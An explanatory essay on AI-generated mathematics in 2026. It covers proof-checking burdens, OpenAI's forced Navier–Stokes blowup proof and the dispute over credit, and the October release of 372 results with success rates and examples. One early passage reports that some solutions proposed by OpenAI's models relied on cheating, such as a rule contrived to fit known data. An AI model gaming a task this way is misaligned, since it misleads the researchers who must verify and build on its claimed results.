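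One of the STOC results concerns problems in which a computer must find a point where a bowl-shaped function is zero or less. Bolzano constructed such a function, a degree-four polynomial with rational coefficients, for which the only solution has an irrational coordinate. An algorithm that outputs rational numbers therefore cannot give the solution exactly.

The source authors are well placed to judge whether an answer addresses the question they meant. Some plan to add Bolzano's results to revised versions of their papers, so later readers will find the question and answer together.

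### Whether to clear these questions

Answering small questions makes the literature more reliable. A reader who finds "we do not know whether" in a paper from 2009 has to search for later work before relying on that statement. A proof, a counterexample or a pointer to an existing theorem saves later readers that search. It can also let somebody resume work they had put aside, as in Beanland's case.

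Acuaviva and Acuaviva found proofs harder to verify than to generate. If each of their 228 unreviewed solutions and counterexamples took a specialist one day to check, the whole set would take about a working year. The specialists who can do this work also referee papers by other mathematicians. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves.

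Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* that OpenAI tried its internal models on their list of open problems. The models returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of the solutions genuine, but at least 4 relied on cheating, such as a rule contrived to match the known data without explaining it. Others still needed assessment, and all the material was poorly written. The team wants to share it with researchers willing to work through a proof, write it up and present it at conferences, and wants people to understand each result before anyone builds on it.

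Research students may also lose a source of good first problems. A small, precise question left over from a supervisor's paper suits a new student because it is manageable and nobody else is in a hurry to solve it. If a machine can answer it overnight, a student who spends six months on it risks finding the answer online before finishing. Acuaviva and Acuaviva's scan of nearly 35,000 functional analysis papers flagged 42,483 possible open problems, so there are plenty of other questions, but the same pipeline can work through those too.

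Students can also use these systems, and the Banach space study is part of Antonio Acuaviva's doctoral research. Checking and rewriting a proof teaches students a good deal, though probably not how to find one. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that if employers value AI-assisted theorems less, young researchers will have a reason to hide their use of AI.

On balance, it makes sense to begin with questions that somebody wants answered. Beanland had a specific use for the theorem on cosingular operators and knew the subject well enough to judge a proof. A proof that nobody is waiting for can stay in a database, clearly labelled as unchecked, until somebody needs it.

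## Euler and Navier–Stokes: a prized problem solved by thousands of agents

Many mathematicians were waiting for an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but neither he nor anyone after him could show that these solutions stay smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found a blowup, which settled the question for a version of the equations that only a handful of people had been exploring.

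### The equations

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0,

where u(x, t) is the velocity and p(x, t) the pressure. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the further change that a parcel undergoes as it moves to places where the velocity is different. Here u multiplies its own derivatives, which causes most of the difficulty.
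- −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure.
- νΔu is the friction between neighbouring parcels. It smooths out differences in velocity, as the similar term in the heat equation does for temperature. The constant ν is the viscosity.
- f is an external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much fluid enters any region as leaves it. Setting ν = 0 gives the Euler equations.

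### Why energy does not rule out a singularity

The kinetic energy of the fluid is E = ½∫|u|² dx. Multiplying the first equation by u and integrating gives

dE/dt = −ν∫|∇u|² dx + ∫f·u dx.

The nonlinear term and the pressure drop out because they only move energy around. Without an external force, the energy E cannot grow. This limits the motion of the fluid as a whole, but fluid in a very small region can move very fast without containing much energy.

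If u(x, t) solves the unforced equations, then so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the new flow is half as wide, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time to evolve. The square of its speed is four times as large, but it fills only an eighth of the volume, so it has half the energy.

Suppose a flow takes one second to turn into a half-size copy of itself, the copy does the same in a quarter of a second, the next in a sixteenth, and so on. After 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, the fluid has gone through infinitely many copies and its speed has grown without limit. Viscosity removes half as much energy at each stage as at the one before, so a finite supply of energy is enough. In two dimensions, each copy would fill a quarter of the previous copy's area instead of an eighth of its volume, and viscosity would remove the same amount of energy at every stage, so a finite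 supply would run out after finitely many copies.

So the energy law rules out such a sequence in two dimensions but not in three. Determining whether any three-dimensional solution behaves similarly is much harder.

### The Clay Institute's four alternatives

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the prize problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

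| Alternative | Domain | External force | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth initial velocity leads to a solution that stays smooth |
| B | A periodic box | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth initial velocity and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time |
| D | A periodic box | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth initial velocity and force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |

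In A and C, the initial velocity must also fade quickly at large distances. Only C allows a force, so it is not the exact opposite of A, and a proof of C could leave A undecided.

OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) proves C, with D as a corollary. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force that acts in a bounded region for a limited time and sets a motionless fluid moving. The velocity is smooth at every time before t = 1 and the energy stays bounded, but the maximum speed grows without limit as t approaches 1.

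Statements C and D of Fefferman's problem explicitly allow a force, so the proof settles the problem as he stated it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) nevertheless interpreted the company's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt about whether a forced blowup qualifies. Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that within a week the Clay Institute said it was considering an announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled".

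The force has to be smooth because otherwise the problem would be trivial. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, substitute it into the unforced equations, and call the amount by which it fails to satisfy them f. For example, a force of 1/(1 − t)² makes a particle's speed grow as 1/(1 − t), but the force also becomes infinite at t = 1. The difficulty is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force and all its derivatives stay finite.

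### The equations without a force

Most specialists had been asking about the unforced equations. Blowup without a force is a stronger result than blowup with one, because zero is a smooth force. With suitable initial data, it proves C and refutes A, or proves D and refutes B, depending on the domain.

Mathematicians now have proofs of unforced blowup for both the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's agents found one for Euler in September, with an initial velocity that is smooth and zero outside a bounded region. The November proof by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu covers Euler in a periodic box. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a proof for Navier–Stokes, with a Lean formalization.

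Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the November results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler proof first because it was already written for human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper came second; its strategy was broadly clear, but he thought it needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day later that the pair had not yet released the main numerical calculation, which other analysts would need to study the full argument.

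Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, classify OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes singularity as Type II and the unforced one as Type I. A singularity is Type I if the speed grows no faster than a constant divided by the square root of the time remaining, and Type II if it grows faster. Earlier theorems had ruled out, under fairly general conditions, unforced singularities that keep exactly the same shape as they shrink. The November solution is discretely self-similar, meaning its shape changes but returns at a regular series of smaller scales.

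### The layer cascade

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, had been building forced singularities for several years with Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University. Most of their colleagues started from numerical candidates like those described earlier, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. By 2023 the two had used it to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force.

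Córdoba, Fuentes-Mesa and Martínez-Zoroa (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the vortex layer cascade method*, explain it with the De Gregorio equation, a one-dimensional model of a spinning fluid:

∂w/∂t + u ∂w/∂x = w Hw + F,  ∂u/∂x = Hw.

Here w corresponds to vorticity, the local rate of rotation. The fluid carries w along at velocity u, which is zero at x = 0. The term w Hw represents the stretching of vortices, which makes them spin faster. H is the Hilbert transform, which turns sin(kx) into −cos(kx), and F is the force.

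A single layer is a rapid ripple, w = −A sin(kx), that fades to zero outside a small interval around x = 0. If we ignore the fading, then Hw = A cos(kx) and u = (A/k) sin(kx). The transport term u ∂w/∂x and the stretching term w Hw both equal −A² sin(kx) cos(kx), so they cancel, and a layer on its own hardly changes.

It has a strong effect on anything much narrower at its centre. Close to x = 0 the layer's velocity is about Ax, which pulls fluid away from the centre on both sides. If v is a second, much narrower layer placed there, then to a good approximation

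∂v/∂t + Ax ∂v/∂x = Av.

The solution is v(x, t) = e^(At) v₀(xe^(−At)), so the height and width of the second layer both grow by a factor of e^(At). With A = 10, they grow by a factor of about 22,000 in one unit of time. If the second layer starts at a height of 0.001, it ends at about 22, more than twice the height of the first layer. If it starts narrow enough, it is still much narrower than the first layer after this growth.

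The second layer can now amplify a third in less than half the time, and the third can amplify a fourth faster still. The stages become short enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and w grows without limit. In a post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) stressed that the fine layers barely affect the coarse ones. A mathematician can therefore design each layer without redoing the earlier ones.

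### Why the force was too rough

The calculation above is approximate. The velocity of the first layer is not exactly Ax, the second layer slightly disturbs the first, and the two terms that cancel within a layer don't cancel perfectly where the ripple fades out. The force F makes up for these errors and also introduces each layer.

For any one layer, this force is small and smooth, but it oscillates rapidly. A ripple of size a and frequency k has slopes of about ak, second derivatives of about ak², and so on. Suppose the errors have size 1/√k, as they roughly do in the simplest version of the method in this model. Layers with frequencies of 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ then add ripples of size 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ to the force. The sizes add up to a finite total, but the slopes grow from 10² to 10⁴ to 10⁸, so the total force is continuous at the moment of blowup but not smooth.

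Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did better for the three-dimensional Euler equations in 2023, with a force that OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* (2026) places in the class C^(1,1/2−ε). The force's first derivatives are bounded and change fairly gradually from point to point, but the class puts no bound on its second derivatives. Alternatives C and D require the force to have derivatives of every order.

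The remedy is to correct each layer with much smaller ripples, called correctors, before adding the next. As it evolves, each corrector produces the opposite of the largest remaining error. In the De Gregorio model, Córdoba and colleagues add two correctors to each layer, which reduces the errors from about 1/√k to nearly 1/k. Other errors prevent further reduction in this simple version.

Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, describes how to obtain a smooth force. If each round of corrections reduced the error by another factor of √k, its size after m rounds would be k^(−(m+1)/2), small enough to control derivatives up to about order m/2. No fixed number of rounds controls derivatives of every order, so the number of rounds has to increase from layer to layer. For any particular derivative, all but finitely many layers then contribute almost nothing.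 The approximation to the background velocity must also become more accurate with each layer.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used this idea. In 2024 they proved that solutions of the incompressible porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand, can blow up under a force whose spatial derivatives all stay bounded. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that also works for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. In a September 2026 paper on porous media, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu made the force smooth in time as well as in space.

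### How OpenAI's two proofs work

OpenAI's Euler proof also uses a sequence of waves, each amplifying the next, and cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work several times. The main difference is that all the waves are present in the fluid from the start, rather than being added along the way.

At each stage the proof takes an exact solution of the unforced equations, called the parent, and adds a localised wave to its initial velocity. The wave is extremely weak at first, but the parent's motion amplifies it until it produces much steeper velocity gradients than the parent does. This gives another exact solution, called the child, which becomes the next parent. Because the initial waves shrink quickly from stage to stage, their sum is a smooth initial velocity. The solution that starts from this velocity cannot stay smooth, because it would then have to follow the successive children closely,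 and their gradients grow without limit within a bounded time.

The Navier–Stokes proof works differently. Its main component is a vortex around a vertical axis, with a slender core. Fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upwards and downwards, while the core contracts and spins faster. If τ is the time remaining before the singularity, then

- the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2),
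- its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), and
- its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h),

where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The volume is proportional to the height and the square of the radius, so the energy of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2−3h). If the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the radius falls by a factor of 1,000 and the speed rises by slightly more than 1,000, but the energy falls by a factor of at least 660.

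This vortex alone does not satisfy the equations. In a ring-shaped region around the core, where the fast flow joins a calmer exterior, the momentum imbalance becomes infinite at t = 1. The proof fills this region with rapidly oscillating pulses. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but their transport of momentum does not, just as sin x averages zero while sin² x averages 1/2. The proof uses two families of pulses whose combined transport of momentum cancels the infinite part of the imbalance. An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, the vortex amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it. Further corrections leave a force that is smooth through t = 1.

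In the cascade, each layer outgrows the one before, whereas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof the vortex produces the infinite speed and the pulses only correct its momentum balance. Laín-Sanclemente still lists the proof among applications of the cascade method, and both constructions use ever finer oscillations to keep a force smooth. The historical part of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

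The paper is 166 pages long, and its Lean version has 616,000 lines. Shortly after the announcement, Gamburd wrote that no human was known to have read the whole paper. By contrast, Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of the forced Euler proof to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one.

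By late November, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University had written a two-part exposition of the argument and then a simplified, self-contained proof. They replace several stages of the original background flow with an exact formula, and most of the successive pulse corrections with a single fixed-point argument. The proof is still more than 110 pages long.

Lei and Ren also show that the blowup can occur under an arbitrarily weak external force if the fluid starts in motion. They restart the flow shortly before the singularity and rescale it. Making a flow ten times larger, and correspondingly slower, weakens the force on it a thousandfold.

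### Five days in September

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones and on some problems they considered easier, including Euler. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove A or B and others C or D.

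Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

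The run took about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. It therefore seems to overlap with the 50 hours spent on Euler. If so, the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution for less than two days.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), so the search cost more than the prize. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) across all the problems, including 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's actual cost may have been quite different.

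More than half of the tokens went to other problems. The run solved one of the six open Millennium problems, but OpenAI moved agents away from the other five before the agents had finished, so one in six is not a normal success rate.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. They describe this as a personal collaboration, separate from their employers. They used Claude and OpenAI's models, including Codex. Progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. A week later they had verified the Euler proof in Lean, but the text was so bad that they planned to spend several more weeks rewriting it.

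They released three papers just before midnight on September 7, after learning that word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

In a statement published with the papers, Buckmaster said that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after hearing about the pair's work. The choice of a forced blowup also made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions, he got no answer. He said he did not know whether the company had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

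OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. OpenAI says it believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it contacted them on September 6 to offer a simultaneous release and to recognise their priority. It says it then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, and it recognises their priority for that result.

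OpenAI's account does explain why its agents worked on the forced problem. Alternatives C and D are in the official statement, and the company assigned groups to every version. The Euler proofs are further evidence of independent work, because OpenAI's agents solved the unforced problem and the pair had solved only the forced one. But they are weak evidence about the training data, since a model could have learned a useful technique from the pair's sessions and applied it to a different problem. Although outsiders can check the proof, they would need access to OpenAI's training records to find out whether this happened.

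The rumour was also a useful hint, and OpenAI acted on it the same day. Gowers's measure of difficulty, described earlier, is the number of hints an expert would need to find a proof. News that somebody has just solved a famous problem is such a hint because it suggests that current methods are enough and that a large search may succeed.

An anonymous Belgian researcher, in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), objects that the Navier–Stokes paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Readers therefore cannot tell who chose the strategy, or which steps came from the company's staff and which from the agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether other researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The question is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate,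 because the company that supplied a tool to Buckmaster and Alpöge was also competing with them.

The question of data remains unresolved, but the pair's position has changed since September. In November they proved the unforced version of the problem, after OpenAI had solved the forced version.

### Programme, search and money

The human programme contributed most to the forced Euler result. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the growth mechanism, the use of a force, and a way to smooth it for a simpler equation. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea and has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Alpöge, Buckmaster and their language models still needed most of a year to find a version that worked for harder equations.

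The human contribution to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is harder to measure. The agents could read published papers, and they started from an Euler solution that resembles the cascade. But the contracting vortex and the two families of pulses do not come from the cascade. OpenAI's paper traces parts of the pulse mechanism to older work on rotating fluids and on oscillating solutions of the Euler equations. So the agents appear to have combined ideas from several areas, and their search probably deserves more credit than it does for forced Euler. OpenAI's staff also made important choices, such as moving agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result.

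Money seems to have mattered much less for Euler than for Navier–Stokes. A hundred agents working for 50 hours come to 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would come to 880,000. If the Navier–Stokes tokens cost $6.5 million and both runs cost the same per agent-hour, the Euler proof would have cost about $37,000. The figure could easily be twice as high, because the 10,000 agents may not all have run for the full 88 hours, but many research grants could still cover it.

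The Next Web argues that only organisations that can spend millions will be able to reproduce such results. But two mathematicians proved the unforced Navier–Stokes result within eleven weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's spending mainly made its result come sooner. The comparison isn't exact, because Alpöge works at an AI company and the November proof also relied heavily on AI and may have required expensive computing too.

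### Did experts pass over the idea?

Experts had already considered a blowup possible, but accounts differ on how many expected one. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed in a singularity for Navier–Stokes. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a post on a mathematics blog, many PDE specialists had said over the years that blowup was the right way to bet. Opinion shifted after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's simulations pointed to a singularity for Euler in a cylinder. By September 2026, Tao (2026) could describe Navier–Stokes blowup, with or without a force, as widely expected in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*.

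Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts usually left the force out of the equations because they assumed it wouldn't affect whether a blowup occurs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force gave them extra freedom. They could add each layer just when they needed it and use the force to absorb the errors.

Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo had already used a force, singular at the initial time, to prove that a fluid starting from rest can move in more than one way. But their result concerns uniqueness rather than blowup, and few people were trying to produce a blowup with a smooth force. In this respect the Navier–Stokes problem resembles the unit distance problem, where most of the effort had also gone into other approaches.

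This makes the forced result somewhat weaker evidence of what AI systems can do than 90 years of failure would suggest, because mathematicians spent most of those years on the unforced problem. This objection does not apply to the November proof. Its strategy was to build a rigorous proof on a numerical candidate, which Tao describes as one of the expected paths. Specialists knew of this plan, but nobody had managed to carry it out.

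## OpenAI's October 2026 release: 372 problems at once

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after announcing the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most of the results had needed only one agent each, whereas the Navier–Stokes search used thousands of agents on one problem. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

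OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

### Two success rates

OpenAI counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted, a success rate of 9.3%, but it included substantial progress as well as resolved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted. The 4,000 is a round number, and if the true figure were between 3,500 and 4,500, the rate for full solutions would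 be between 5.2% and 6.7%.

Both rates are higher than GPT-6 Astra's 2.9% in the benchmark run on Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures. The comparison is loose because the benchmark accepted only Lean proofs, and fewer than half of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Bloom had also picked his conjectures for their difficulty, and outsiders don't know how hard OpenAI's 4,000 problems were. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with the 45% they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. A fall of that size is probably due more to the choice of problems than to the model.

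Still, OpenAI published the number of attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom had found missing from most announcements. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

The three-hour figure covers only the successes. Leech and colleagues convert it, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens and between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the whole project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The benchmark's figure of about $10,000 for an Erdős conjecture falls within that range. Failures may have cost more, since a search that finds a proof can stop early. But even at 20 million tokens each, 4,000 attempts would have used 80 billion tokens, fewer than the 130 billion OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes alone.

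Some of the 372 results depend on others. One paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other papers in the release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it too. OpenAI withdrew three papers soon after the release, and anyone who wants to use one of the others has to check what it depends on.

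### What OpenAI did not disclose

Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the results, so readers can check what the model was told for fewer than 3% of them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for the same ten. "One prompt" could mean a bare statement of the problem or a page of advice, and a prompt can contain part of the answer, as Xu's question about rapidly repeating flows did.

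The day after the release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had also not explained its procedure, the model's design or how it had trained the model. He argued that without those details, nobody can tell whether the system's ability extends beyond mathematics. His claim that "We know nothing about the failure rate" goes too far, because the count of 4,000 implies that about 91% of the attempts produced no result that OpenAI counted.

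The overall success rate of 9.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI selected the problems. Henry Wilton made this complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments on a mathematics blog. If OpenAI chose problems that seemed to suit the model, 9.3% overstates how well it would do on a typical open problem. If OpenAI used an automatic search to take thousands of questions from papers, some were probably badly worded or already answered, and the rate on the sound ones could be higher or lower. Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would also help analysts, because hours of failed attempts are some evidence that a question is hard, and such evidence is difficult to get in any other way.

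### A strip without zeros

Many mathematicians thought the most surprising result was a theorem about the long-studied Riemann zeta function. The theorem is usually classed as number theory, but the zeta function is a function of a complex variable, and the tools come largely from analysis.

For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

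Analysts extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number s except 1. Its zeros in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1 determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula approximates the number of primes below x. A zero with real part β adds an error that grows roughly like x^β, so the zeros farthest to the right add the largest errors. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero in the strip lies on its centre line, where β = 1/2.

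In 1899 Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved that a region beside the right-hand edge of the strip contains no zeros. The region's width shrinks to zero as one goes up the strip. Later mathematicians widened the region slightly, but until October 2026 nobody could exclude zeros from any vertical strip of fixed width, however thin.

The 199-page paper in OpenAI's release proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem limits the error in the standard formula for this count to about 10³⁵, or a thousandth of the total. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰.

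The theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes leaving a given remainder, such as 3 when divided by 4. It rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1. Number theorists could not disprove their existence for decades and had to allow for them in many proofs. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem.

Specialists had expected such a result to come only with a proof of the full hypothesis, if at all. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a powerful partial result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the hypothesis itself. Tim Santens wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

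The method seems less surprising than the theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote one reader who judged its originality to be "nothing much". So mathematicians may have had most of the parts for some time without seeing how to join them, even though the problem was well studied.

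The theorem is a poor guide to what three hours of computing can do. OpenAI has said that it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed six weeks later and made the 7/8 bound obsolete for the zeta function.

### A slightly faster Fourier transform

Another result concerns a question in theoretical computer science about computing the Fourier transform, which analysts use constantly. The transform splits a function into ripples. On the metal ring, for example, the heat equation shrinks a ripple of frequency k by a factor of e^(−μk²t) in time t. A program can therefore find the temperature at a later time by splitting the starting temperature into ripples, shrinking each one and adding them up. Many programs for solving PDEs repeat such a step thousands of times.

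Computing the Fourier transform of n temperature measurements directly takes about n² steps. James Cooley and John Tukey's fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

Since then, theorists have mostly tried to prove that n log n is the limit. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved this for methods that only add numbers and multiply them by constants of bounded size. Nobody could remove the restriction on the constants. As with the unit distance problem, what most researchers were trying to prove turned out to be false.

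OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than n log n. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), though he may not have meant the exponent to be exact. If it is exact, and constant factors are ignored, the method saves about six millionths of one step in a calculation with a million measurements. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the method soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

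The theorem matters because it disproves the supposed limit, which raised the question of where the real limit is. In November OpenAI answered this for the standard model, in which an algorithm may only add numbers and multiply them by constants of any size. About n√(log n) steps are enough, and no algorithm in that model can succeed with fewer.

### How prized were the problems?

The number of problems solved is, by itself, a poor measure of progress. Tao pointed out in September that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, for instance by asking for a digit of π too far along for any computer to reach. Most such problems lead to no further mathematics. He compared good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, and warned that people are now using them up faster than they can replace them.

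Leech and colleagues compared the October results with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) to find out how many concern good problems, and counted 90 matches. ProofAtlas is a website that ranks problems by asking language models to compare them in pairs, considering how central each problem is to its field, how far its influence extends, how famous it is and whether it has practical consequences. A statistical model then combines the judgements on 1,273 candidates into a single ranking, giving full weight to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and slightly less to two families of Chinese models.

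These numbers allow a rough test of the idea that AI systems solve only problems people have ignored. The model had 90 results on the top 500 problems, so its success rate on them was at least 18%, the rate if it attempted all 500. On the other problems, it had 282 results from between 3,500 and 4,000 attempts, a rate of 7% or 8%. Its success rate was therefore at least twice as high on the prized problems as on the rest.

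There are several reasons to treat this with caution. The list contains related and nested problems, so one paper can account for more than one entry. Some of the 90 matches may be special cases. OpenAI may also have used more computing power on famous problems, as it seems to have done for the zeta function. Language models learn what is important from the same papers that made a problem famous, and OpenAI built some of the judges. But these faults seem unlikely to have turned a tendency to solve obscure problems into a result this lopsided. One plausible explanation is that famous problems have decades of partial results for a model to build on.

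ProofAtlas classes 40 of its 500 problems as analysis or PDEs, so at most 40 of the 90 matches can be in those fields. One of the 40 is whether measurements of voltage and current on the surface of an object determine how well each part of the inside conducts electricity, even when the conductivity changes abruptly from point to point. Number theory has nearly three times as many entries. This may reflect the subject's fame more than its importance, since a question about whole numbers is easier to state and name than one about estimates for an equation.

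In December djbinder published a ranking of problems based on how often research papers mention them, rather than on a model's opinion. In the previous six months, AI systems or people who relied heavily on them had resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. The recent pace is about 70 times the earlier average.

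Mentions are good evidence that people cared about a problem, but weaker evidence that they worked on it. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis to prove something else. Counting mentions also favours large fields and problems with recognisable names, and it misses questions that appear only in a sentence of one paper, as many open problems in analysis do. The ranking shows that not all AI solutions concern neglected questions, but because of these limitations it can't be used to estimate the share that do.

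djbinder also checked whether AI systems mainly find counterexamples, which would suit a machine that can try many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the results that people obtained in the previous decade. In the October release, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%.

Specialists' accounts also indicate that these problems had not been neglected. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field among the release's group theory results, including one he had tried many times with ChatGPT. Wilton named three problems he cared about a lot and said there were at least ten others. Neither had yet checked the proofs, but both knew the problems well.

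### AI in ordinary research papers

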